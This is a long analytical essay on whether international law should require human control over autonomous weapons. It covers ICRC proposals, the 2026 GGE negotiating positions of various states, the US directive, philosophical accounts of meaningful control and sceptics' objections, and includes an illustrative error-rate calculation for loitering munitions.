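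One requirement would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while an army uses it to move soldiers, but if it goes back to carrying only civilians, a weapon still set to attack it may hit them. A tank is very unlikely to switch to civilian use. The restriction would therefore make such errors much less likely, but it would also stop a force from using the weapon against a bridge or an occupied house, even when the attack would be lawful and a person was watching. The ICRC evidently thinks the reduced risk justifies this limit, and it has warned elsewhere of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, forces use such weapons (ICRC, 2026).

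The other rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expected them to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. The ban would apply regardless of any time limits, perimeters or human supervision a military put in place.

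### Controlling the effects instead of the weapon

The ICRC distinguishes control over a weapon from control over its effects. A person controls a weapon by steering it or being able to stop it, and controls its effects by determining what it can hit and whom it can harm, much of which can often be done in advance. Even in air defence, where Singapore doubted that anyone could intervene in time, the crew can choose when to switch the system on, which direction it covers and how fast an object must be moving to count as a target, and can warn civilian aircraft away. Conversely, an operator with a perfect video link and an abort switch may still be unable to limit the harm if the warhead is too large for the street below.

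The ICRC describes control as layered in the United Nations transcript of the September session, with states first ruling out the weapons that are hardest to control and then applying at least the measures in the draft to the rest. The ICRC also told the UN secretary-general that the principle of control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty did not explicitly require "human control".

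It is less clear how long control over effects has to last. If a sound prediction before launch were always enough, control would amount to forecasting. Norway objected that IHL requires constant care to spare civilians and a fresh assessment when circumstances change. It didn't ask for continuous control, but it held that whenever the law requires a new judgement, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon. Similarly, Pakistan did not think a commander's diligence could replace the ability to change what the weapon does, which even a careful commander may lack.

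Boulanin and colleagues had similarly concluded that a person needs to supervise the weapon, and be able to intervene, in all but the most static and predictable settings. So although controlling a weapon's effects is a different task from controlling the weapon, users will often need some control over the weapon to control its effects.

The measures in the draft also contain no numbers, and the ICRC pointed out to the session that they set no maximum area or search time. A single limit would be hard to choose, because a forty-minute search might be cautious over open sea from which a navy has excluded other ships, but even four minutes might be reckless beside a market. A limit strict enough for the market would prevent a ship at sea from defending itself. Boulanin and colleagues likewise found no combination of measures that fitted every scenario, and thought that writing technical detail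 into a rule might be counterproductive.

Leaving out the numbers gives militaries freedom to interpret the requirement, and Sri Lanka warned that they could invoke "operational context" to lower the standard. Treating every measure as a minimum, as the ICRC did, would limit that freedom. Even then, the ICRC read some of the September wording as requiring only that users be able to limit the weapon's effects and deactivate it, not that they actually do so. The United States wanted stricter language than the ICRC on limiting effects. It argued that "can" was too weak, since being able to limit harm does not satisfy the law if nobody does it.

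### A worked example with assumed numbers

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the limits on area, time and number of engagements interact. A commander sends a loitering munition to search 30 square kilometres for air-defence radars for 40 minutes. At the start, the area contains 0.5 civilian objects per square kilometre that resemble a radar, and 6 more enter every hour. The munition has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a radar.

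If the munition examines everything in the area, it meets 30 × 0.5 = 15 look-alikes already there at the start and 6 × 40/60 = 4 that arrive during the search. The expected number of wrong matches is therefore (15 + 4) × 0.02 = 0.38. If the errors are independent, there is about a 32% chance of at least one. The table shows the results if the commander shortens the search, shrinks the area or does both. It assumes that the number of new arrivals falls in proportion to the area.

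| Area and time | Look-alikes at the start | Look-alikes that enter | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 square km, 40 minutes | 15 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 30 square km, 10 minutes | 15 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 5 square km, 40 minutes | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 5 square km, 10 minutes | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the smaller area, because most of the look-alikes were there from the start. Search time would matter more beside a busy road. If 60 look-alikes an hour entered the larger area, cutting the search from 40 minutes to 10 would reduce the expected number from 1.1 to 0.5. The assumption about arrivals makes little difference here. If arrivals fell in proportion to the length of the boundary instead of the area, the last figure in the table would be closer to 0.06.

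The type of target affects the other two inputs. Lorries have far more civilian look-alikes than radars do, and civilians may drive the same model as the army, in which case the sensor cannot tell them apart. The 2% error rate has to come from testing. If the manufacturer tested the munition in a desert and the commander uses it over a suburb, the commander doesn't know the error rate there, and the calculation looks more precise than it is.

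A cap on engagements matters mainly for a launcher with many munitions or a gun that can keep firing, because a single loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. Suppose a launcher or gun of this kind searches the larger area for 40 minutes, attacks everything it identifies as a target and finds no real targets. If its errors are independent, a cap of one attack reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks only from 0.38 to 0.32, because the system would rarely make two errors in one mission even without the cap.

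But the errors may not be independent. Suppose the weapon makes no mistakes in 98% of missions, but in the other 2% the local farmers use a vehicle that it always mistakes for a radar. The average error rate is still 2% and the expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.38, but all of them come from the 2% of missions in which the weapon attacks all 19 look-alikes. A cap of one attack reduces the expected number to 0.02, and a cap of two reduces it to 0.04. The cap is therefore most useful against systematic faults, which testing in the wrong environment is also likely to miss.

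Norway gave the United Nations session a similar reason for restoring the cap. It accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but it wanted concrete guidance. It saw a limit on engagements before someone must reauthorise the weapon as a practical way to keep the results in line with what commanders intended. In the farming example, someone who had to look at the first strike before allowing a second would have a good chance of noticing the tractor. Nigeria also wanted the cap back, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

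The commander can use these figures to estimate the risk and get an idea of which limit would reduce it most, but still has to decide whether to launch. An expected 0.05 wrong matches could be too many if the look-alikes are full buses and the radar matters little.

### Tracking and tracing

The measures do not specify what makes an arrangement of people and machines count as control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their answer on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process fails the first test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend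 the process to include the machines through which people act, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, both of which they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the circumstances were different. Suppose a commander has a reason not to attack if children are present. The system would have to detect any children who were there and hold its fire, and it would have to avoid reporting children who were not there. A system that detected children and attacked anyway would track the facts but not the commander's reasons.

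A weapon can have a good record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled any husky in the snow a wolf. Their military example is a ship's defence system that treats an incoming Exocet missile fired by an enemy as friendly because allies use that model. The weapon in the farming example performs perfectly in 98% of missions, but it has the same fault, because it responds to something other than what makes an object a radar.

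Tracking comes in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice someone may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They don't supply one, so their account has the same gap as the GGE's draft. *Meaningful human control* (2021) likewise describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and notes that engineers still lack a general description of the system properties that would satisfy them.

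Tracing means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands it and can answer for what it does. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving carefully at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink. The case of an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system is more complicated. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, but can do so only with the help of engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible if they have failed in their duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users have a duty to check the system and that designers have a duty to make checking possible.

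The tracing condition demands more of a military than having a chain of command. Every officer in the chain might sign the order for a search without any of them understanding how the munition recognises a radar. They would have formally followed the draft's first measure but failed the tracing condition. Training and understandable interfaces, which the draft puts in separate parts, would allow someone in the chain to meet it.

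The account is less definite about whose reasons the system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they may belong to designers, programmers and legislators as well as the operator. They add that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones that give it its purpose. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, a munition could match its target correctly after a ceasefire had removed the reason for attacking it.

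This openness about whose reasons count sets the philosophical account apart from the approach of SIPRI and the ICRC. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control by the users in a specific attack. A munition that cannot detect when a troop bus goes back to carrying civilians would fail both tests, but the tests could give different results for the kind of weapon that Finland described to the GGE, whose onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point of an authorised operation. If that weapon reliably responded to its designers' reasons for sparing civilians, and someone understood it and could answer for it, it might meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Boulanin and colleagues would consider the abort function a useful safeguard, but would still require the commander to know enough about the area, and have enough influence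 over the weapon, to judge the attack.

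## The case for human judgement without a separate control standard

Several governments agree that a commander has to judge an attack before launching it, but deny that the law of war also imposes a duty to control the weapon. The American version of this position is based on one sentence in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the internal directive that also supplied the functional definition of an autonomous weapon. Designers must make it possible for a weapon's users to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's replacement, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), changed "shall" to "will" and kept the rest of the sentence. A Department of Defense official called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

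The wording requires less than it seems to, because designers must leave room for judgement but nobody is obliged to exercise it. A separate requirement, included in the Department of Defense's 2023 summary, is that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The judgement concerns "the use of force", so a commander can arguably assess an attack as a whole without assessing each target that the weapon later finds. The sentence also doesn't define what level of judgement is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) valued the reference to human judgement but complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of 2012.

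Like the control requirement campaigners want, the sentence covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by reclassifying a product. The classification still matters elsewhere in the directive, because only certain autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials. The directive also excludes mines.

Human judgement and human control can each exist without the other. Suppose a commander has good intelligence that an area contains only enemy radars and that civilians will stay away for the next hour, and launches a loitering munition that nobody can recall. The commander has judged that the attack will be lawful, but the munition selects the radar and the moment to strike. If a civilian weather crew drives in after twenty minutes with a radar of its own, the original judgement was still reasonable, but nobody can call off the attack. An operator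 with live video and a working abort switch does control the weapon, but exercises no judgement if they never ask whether the target is worth the harm to bystanders.

In papers to the GGE, the United States has focused on whether a weapon does what people intend. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) explicitly says that autonomous functions can be used to engage specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The ICRC sees this ignorance as the core of the problem, but the United States considers it acceptable if the weapon does what people intend. A 2024 United States submission repeated that what matters legally is how people use a weapon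 and what they expect it to do, not how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

### The unfinished revision of the directive

The American sentence may not last. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, as the government now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in a client note titled *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, dated the memorandum to 5 June and thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

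The 90 days ran out on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Tan (2026) relayed a *Washington Post* article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua and added that the government had not published a new version by late September.

The memorandum contains little detail about what a new version of the directive would require, and it doesn't mention human judgement. It does direct officials to make sure that AI for national security is "controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The updated directive has to be consistent with that policy. For weapons that use AI, the American government has therefore ordered its officials to secure something close to what campaigners call control, while it opposes control as a legal standard in Geneva.

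Those two positions are compatible because a government can rewrite its own policy at any time, which is also why the policy might not reassure other states. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, and so not to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones abroad.

### Control as a means of obeying the law

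The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) heard the fullest version of the legal argument on 1 September 2026, when it spent most of a day on four paragraphs about the human role. The chair had proposed wording that said compliance with international law requires "control and human judgment". Under this wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined, based on the attack's expected effects, that it would comply with international humanitarian law.

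In the United Nations transcript of the morning session, the American delegate says that any use of such a weapon is an attack, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply. Those rules require people to make certain judgements in good faith, on the information they have at the time. People must then carry out those judgements through direct or indirect control, which can include steps they take before launch. The United States accepted all of this as part of implementing the law, but it would not accept a standard of control and judgement with its own compulsory measures. Under such a standard, an officer could comply with every rule on attacks and still break the law by skipping one of those measures.

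The delegate also objected to the words "human control", on which the group had never agreed. For decades, engineers have built automatic controls into weapons that carry out human decisions about what the law requires. After launch, for example, the Brimstone missile automatically enforces the boundary its crew has set. No human controls the missile then, but the crew's judgement still determines where it may strike.

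Pakistan's delegate replied that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, that people always take the control measures because they set the area, the duration and the target profile. The delegate added that if the text attached "human" only to judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Portugal made a similar point. This part of the disagreement is largely about wording. The American delegation described an automatic boundary as control that carries out a human judgement, and Pakistan would describe it as human control by automatic means, but the missile behaves the same way under both descriptions. Pakistan itself thought the two camps might be closer than they seemed.

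The disagreement is over how much a commander must be able to do after launch. In a second statement that day, the United States named three things it considers always necessary: a responsible chain of command through which people apply the rules, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. How thorough each must be depends on what is feasible, such as how much time there is for an assessment. Neutralising a weapon, or intervening while it operates, is sometimes not feasible. The United States still proposed a new clause on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement "to the extent feasible", in reply to delegations worried about long gaps between a decision and its effects.

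This position demands more than simply rejecting control, and feasibility is a familiar idea in the law of precautions and in the CCW's protocols. But what is feasible in battle depends partly on what equipment a government bought years earlier. A force whose munitions have no data link can truthfully report that it was not feasible to call off a strike. The control requirement that Ireland proposed the same day would close this gap, because people would have to remain able to act on their judgement whatever equipment they used. The American directive touches on the same problem by addressing designers, but an "appropriate" level of judgement may well not require a data link.

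### Whether a rule on human control already exists

Turkey argued that human control over the use of force is not a rule of customary law. Custom becomes binding when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Turkey said that practice with these weapons was still forming, so no separate customary rule existed. It fully supported human control as policy, but wanted the text to express a common understanding instead of a legal standard. The United States welcomed the point, and Australia also held that control and judgement are means of complying with IHL, not a separate obligation.

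Turkey is probably right about customary law. Rosert and Sauer, who want the rule, also accept that states have not yet made it, and Denmark told the session that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control. But this objection concerns only current law. The GGE's mandate was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and Ireland reminded the session that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when new weapons appear. The objection also does not defeat the ICRC's position, which derives control over effects from existing rules.

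A government that favours human control as policy may still strongly oppose making it law, partly because wording in a consensus report can later serve as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Turkey therefore read a statement into the record before the group adopted its report; the statement appears in a separate United Nations transcript. Turkey said it understood the references to control and human judgement to create no standard beyond existing IHL, and the word "must" to restate only the obligations that each state already has. This matters to Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the addition to the Geneva Conventions that sets out precautions in attack in detail. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

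Another argument for leaving control out of the law is that the law should regulate results. Israel wanted the paragraph to focus on the legal outcome, not the decision-making process that leads to it. For Czechia, the decisive question was whether people can use a system lawfully in the circumstances they expect, whatever autonomous functions it has. The United States (2019) had earlier told the group that these technologies could strengthen compliance with IHL, including by reducing the risk of civilian casualties. If an autonomous weapon would hit fewer civilians than a supervised one, a strict duty of supervision would lead to more civilian deaths.

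That possibility deserves weight, and someone who objects only to civilian deaths has no good answer to it. But the objection from dignity doesn't depend on error rates, as Rosert and Sauer pointed out when they chose it. A commander also can't rely on a weapon's better record without knowing that it holds in the place of the attack, and providing that knowledge is much of the purpose of the proposed control measures.

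### Continuous supervision and air defence

Israel objected to combining "judgment" and "control" in the phrase "human judgment and control" because some readers may take it to mean that a person must supervise the weapon throughout its operation, though it acknowledged that other readings were possible. In its view, people can exercise judgement without watching continuously, through the design of the system, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Israel also objected to the chair's condition that people "determine" the legality of the attack, since this might require a new human decision for every use.

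Most supporters of a control requirement were not asking for continuous supervision. Stop Killer Robots told the session that meaningful human control, as it understood the term, did not require constant direct control over a system. It wanted control always to be sufficient, but the measures for achieving it could vary. The ICRC did not ask for constant direct control either. Norway and Turkey, which disagreed about nearly everything else in these paragraphs, both wanted to restore an earlier sentence stating that constant direct human control was not implied.

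The stricter reading that Israel raised did have support. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole and argued that letting algorithms operate without continuous oversight undermines distinction and precautions. It also acknowledged the practical side of control in operations and welcomed attempts at a compromise. A government that signs a text has to consider how the least friendly reader will interpret it, so the disclaimer that Norway and Turkey wanted would have been useful to both camps.

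Singapore objected on practical grounds to Ireland's proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". In air defence, threats arrive within seconds, and a person is unlikely to be able to understand the situation and intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore also thought the proposal implied constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It added that the law is based on the effects people expect and does not require perfect prediction.

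Norway did not think that Ireland's wording implied constant control, because people would need to act only when the law required a new judgement. The law may never require one during a few seconds of missile defence over open sea. Germany and Finland had doubts about the wording, and each suggested deleting "throughout the operation" from the end of the sentence, though Germany would have kept the rest.

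Air defence is the best case for Singapore's side, since the engagement is short and the target is usually a missile. Ireland did not want a decision made before activation to replace human judgement indefinitely, because such a decision means less as the operation goes on. Austria likewise refused any wording that would make a one-off authorisation sufficient. Singapore's example doesn't resolve these objections, because a munition that searches for an hour gives people plenty of time to learn something new. The example supports different requirements for different lengths of operation, which is roughly what a context-dependent duty would produce.

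### Controls other than human ones

In 2013 a British minister promised human control. By September 2026 the British government was describing human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance with international humanitarian law may require, though it insisted on keeping human judgement. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people must judge proportionality. Control measures, some governing people and others governing equipment, then put that judgement into effect.

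The British delegation's reason was that a rule about what one person does at one moment can leave out important safeguards. If a munition mistakes a common farm vehicle for a radar, as in the earlier example, thorough testing might reveal the fault years before any attack, and a software limit might keep the munition away from farmland. The officer who launches it probably could not discover the fault. A military that concentrated on supervising the launch and neglected testing would have more human control in the narrow sense but would kill more farmers.

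Supporters of a control requirement also want testing and technical limits, so they did not object to the list, but they worried about what it might omit. Egypt warned that if a text put control before judgement, a state could treat a system as compliant because of its technical controls alone, with human judgement as an afterthought. Belgium said that control should not be understood as a merely technical or procedural function, detached from human judgement.

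Czechia, which shared the British view of control as a means, suggested a limit that would partly address this worry. Under it, software could recognise and classify objects but should not make the legal assessment, and "indirect" control should not allow a state to pass that assessment to another autonomous system. Without a limit like this, a state could let one program choose the targets and a second certify that the attack was lawful, and call the arrangement indirect control.

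### Leaving the form of control to each state

Russia's position differs from that of the United States. It accepts human control and calls it an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. But according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the week after the GGE finished, Russia holds that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions.

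At the September session, Russia objected to requiring a forecast of an attack's effects as part of human control. Forecasts can turn out wrong, and the delegate asked who would decide afterwards whether a commander had forecast correctly. Russia proposed to say only that people exercise control directly or indirectly in accordance with applicable IHL. It also wanted the measure on the chain of command to omit the human assessment that followed.

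Ukraine's delegate said that international criminal law already considers the effects a commander anticipated, through the "reasonable military commander" standard that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. A court asks what a reasonable commander would have expected with the same information, so an honest and careful forecast does not become a crime just because it turned out wrong. Ukraine also warned that some actors could exploit an undefined notion of control to break the law.

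Other states have defended national discretion better than Russia has. The United States pointed out that states belong to different treaties and implement them through different institutions. France, which backed the chair's text, thought that commanders must determine control case by case and that not every measure is always necessary. India expected a state to adopt one or two of the listed measures, not all of them at once. The law of war has always left commanders this kind of latitude, but under standards such as proportionality that outsiders can apply to what the commander did.

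Russia's wording sets no standard for human control beyond international humanitarian law (IHL). If each state decides for itself what the duty of control requires, it can breach that duty only by ignoring its own decision. Egypt made a milder version of this complaint about the chair's list of measures, which named no one responsible and contained no verb of obligation, so states could treat the measures as aspirations. Bangladesh feared that permissive phrases would make safeguards optional. The following week, Austria warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law.

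The criticism that such a duty binds nobody is fair for Russia's version but less fair for the American one. An officer who launched a weapon without assessing the likely harm to civilians would violate the second of the three measures that the United States considers always necessary, but would already be violating the rules on attacks. Ireland told the session that if the measures became merely illustrative, the text would lose its main added value and only restate IHL. The United States and Israel would not consider that a great loss, because they think IHL is already adequate. Egypt said it would rather acknowledge that more work was needed than agree on language without the substance that had justified the exercise.

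## The case that "control" only moves the dispute

The worry that "human control" might be an empty phrase is older than the GGE. In March 2015, when states had held only one informal meeting on autonomous weapons, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They wrote their paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. They thought that without a clear definition, the phrase at best "merely shifts the debate" to what counts as meaningful, and that at worst governments would base bad policy on it.

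Horowitz and Scharre weren't hostile to the idea, and they offered their own definition. But a month later, in a statement to the CCW meeting, CNAS (2015) declined to say whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it. Similarly, most later sceptics accept that people should have some control over weapons, but doubt that anyone can tell from the phrase what to do.

### Who controls what, when and how much

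It is unclear who has to be in control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander set the rules of engagement, a local commander authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the room is a civilian. All of these decisions matter, and the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't indicate which of them has to be the meaningful one.

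Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, adds software to the chain. *What is meaningful human control anyway* (Modern War Institute, 2023) opens with Trabucco's imaginary Reaper drone, which detects enemy forces in a vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area. The drone sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. An operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public would ask whether the operator had meaningful control, and Trabucco would also ask about the drone's designers and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

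What people have to control is no clearer. UNIDIR had noticed speakers switching between the weapon, its critical functions and the individual attack. Crootof (2016) points out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that an attack has several aspects: why something is a target, how the attacker uses force, who suffers harm, and when and where the attack happens. People may control each to a different degree. A commander who sends a loitering munition to look for radars has complete control over why it attacks and rough control over where, but little over when it strikes or which radar it hits.

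Trabucco distinguishes three stages at which people might exercise control. Developers set the boundaries of the system's behaviour during design, planners decide whether to use it in a city or at sea, and operators supervise it during the engagement itself. Trabucco doesn't say that control belongs to any one stage, or that the three together amount to it, and concludes that meaningful human control (MHC) "is a moving target." That may be true, but it gives a treaty drafter little guidance.

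In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law in British Columbia, finds the same shift in meaning in the paper that introduced the phrase. Article 36 first asked Britain to commit to control over individual attacks, and then asked it not to develop systems that could attack without such control. Control is something people exercise during an attack in the first request, but in the second it is a test for which weapons to forbid, which makes it close to a definition of the weapon. One contributor later explained that the phrase had meant "a set of processes and rules" instead of physical control.

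The widest disagreement is over how much control is enough. Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X requires a person to give informed approval to each of the weapon's actions. State Y requires only that someone can watch and veto them. State Z considers the original programming sufficient. Crootof cites a report that in 2014 an American delegate implied a view similar to State Z's.

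Several groups have tried to narrow the range. In 2014 ICRAC's scholars asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Operators also need proper training, and designers must build and test the weapon for effective control. Crootof thought this was progress, but expected states to argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead.

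The table applies these five standards to a ship's close-in gun with a crew watching it, a loitering munition that nobody can recall, and a satellite-guided bomb that a pilot drops through cloud.

| Is there enough control? | Close-in gun | Loitering munition | Guided bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action (Crootof's State X) | No | No | Yes, if releasing the bomb counts as informed approval |
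| Oversight and veto (State Y) | Yes, if the crew can react in time | No | Only until release |
| Programming alone (State Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICRAC, 2014 | No, since the crew cannot deliberate on each target | No | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Yes | Depends on what the commander knows about the area | Yes, if the planners knew enough |

The answers vary as much as they did under the rival definitions of an autonomous weapon. A government could clear or condemn all three weapons just by choosing what "control" means. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that states are unlikely to adopt any standard that rules out weapons they already use without controversy. The gun and the bomb are two such weapons.

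### A pilot who decides very little

The bomb example comes from Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose and attack targets. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complained that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Ekelhof's 2018 post on the ICRC's blog follows an F-16 pilot through a routine attack on a military compound at night, in heavy rain and cloud. The post was part of a project based on interviews and conversations with over 50 practitioners.

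Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the expected civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range of it, a computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to request approval during the flight.

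This is uncomfortably close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof notes that pressing the switch hardly looks like a considered judgement, but that the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. But Ekelhof thinks asking about the pilot may be the wrong question, because many people share control over an attack by setting its objectives, approving targets, estimating the harm and choosing the weapons. Some of them finish their part before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and would ask how the military organisation as a whole keeps control over its critical decisions.

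Trabucco later reached a similar conclusion in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved. A commander who limits a weapon's targets, area of operation and operating time can achieve more than an operator who tries to intervene at the last moment.

Ekelhof's example is a planned attack on a building that doesn't move, and the post acknowledges that a pilot's legal role may be very different when targets appear unexpectedly. The example also weakens the case for a control requirement less than it might seem to, because somebody in the F-16's chain of command chose that compound and others checked what was there. With the loitering munition, no designer, planner or operator chose the radar that it hit. Spreading decisions across many people explains why a pilot's role can safely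 be small, but it doesn't make the human role in the two attacks equal.

Dividing decisions among several people creates a problem for any rule, because each can hold someone else responsible. The pilot may have trusted the planners, who trusted the intelligence staff. Horowitz and Scharre answer that people may rely on one another's decisions as long as they don't do so blindly and each remains responsible for their own part. This works when people do every part, but it is harder to apply when software does one of them.

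### The argument in four steps

None of these authors sets the objection out formally, but together they support an argument like this:

1. States could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, partly because each preferred a meaning that spared its own weapons.
2. States have not agreed on who must control what, when or how much.
3. Their interests stay the same whichever word a rule depends on, so each will also prefer a meaning of "control" that spares its own weapons.
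4. A rule does not bind an unwilling state if that state can choose what the main term means.

If all four are true, replacing a definition with a control requirement moves the dispute to another word and brings a binding rule no closer.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), who support requiring human control, say in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that shifting the focus to control sidesteps "recalcitrant definitional issues" about autonomy. But they concede that international consensus stops at the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, and they call "meaningful human control" a placeholder that still needs content.

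Trabucco's criticism of Article 36's original three elements (information, action and accountability) is harsher. Trabucco argues that the law already requires commanders to have information about an attack, and that accountability matters afterwards and has no effect on how the weapon behaves. Only the demand that a human take a "positive action" to start an attack adds something, and in Trabucco's view it cancels the advantage of having an autonomous weapon. The two sides disagree about this element, the plainest of the three, because they count attacks differently. Trabucco takes the demand to mean that an operator must authorise each engagement, but Article 36 had accepted that one attack might include several target objects, so a single launch could sometimes be enough.

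*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing "control" with "command" to ease the tension between control and autonomy. It defines meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, which is more than the ICRC or Stop Killer Robots asks for. A government that adopted "command" would still have to decide who commands what, when and how closely.

Britain's case is good evidence for the third premise. The old British doctrine renounced fully autonomous weapons but gave up little by doing so, because of its "higher-level intent" threshold. In the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), Gerald Mako describes a British submission to the UN secretary-general that renounces these weapons again but defines them as ones that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", or outside human responsibility and accountability. Britain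 has replaced a threshold of machine intelligence with one of human control, and the promise still restricts it very little.

Other governments also use the phrase for different policies. Germany says humans must make life-and-death decisions. France, its close partner in the talks, says "partially autonomous" systems can have sufficient human control through policies and measures applied throughout a weapon's life. China objected to the draft's limits on time and area, yet the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that China has consistently said these weapons must stay under meaningful human control.

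The behaviour of the United States doesn't fit this argument so well. If a control requirement bound nobody, an unwilling government could simply accept it. But the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Israel also objected to the term. Governments can have other reasons for avoiding a phrase, but these two evidently thought this one might restrict them.

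That is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, at least in its strong form. A vague term still rules out some readings. Crootof thinks there is little doubt that a well-trained, informed person who approves every action has control, and that an uninformed person who presses a button whenever a light turns red does not. A state can choose its own meaning only for cases between these two, although those cases include most of the weapons in dispute.

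### Easier to settle, or easier to evade

A definition either covers a weapon or doesn't. If negotiators can't agree whether it covers a close-in gun, they can write an exception, but then they have to agree on what the exception covers. A dispute over control allows smaller concessions. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes using time, geography and "discernment" to test whether a system meets the standard. Two governments that disagreed about a forty-minute search could settle on twenty minutes, or allow forty at sea and ten near a town.

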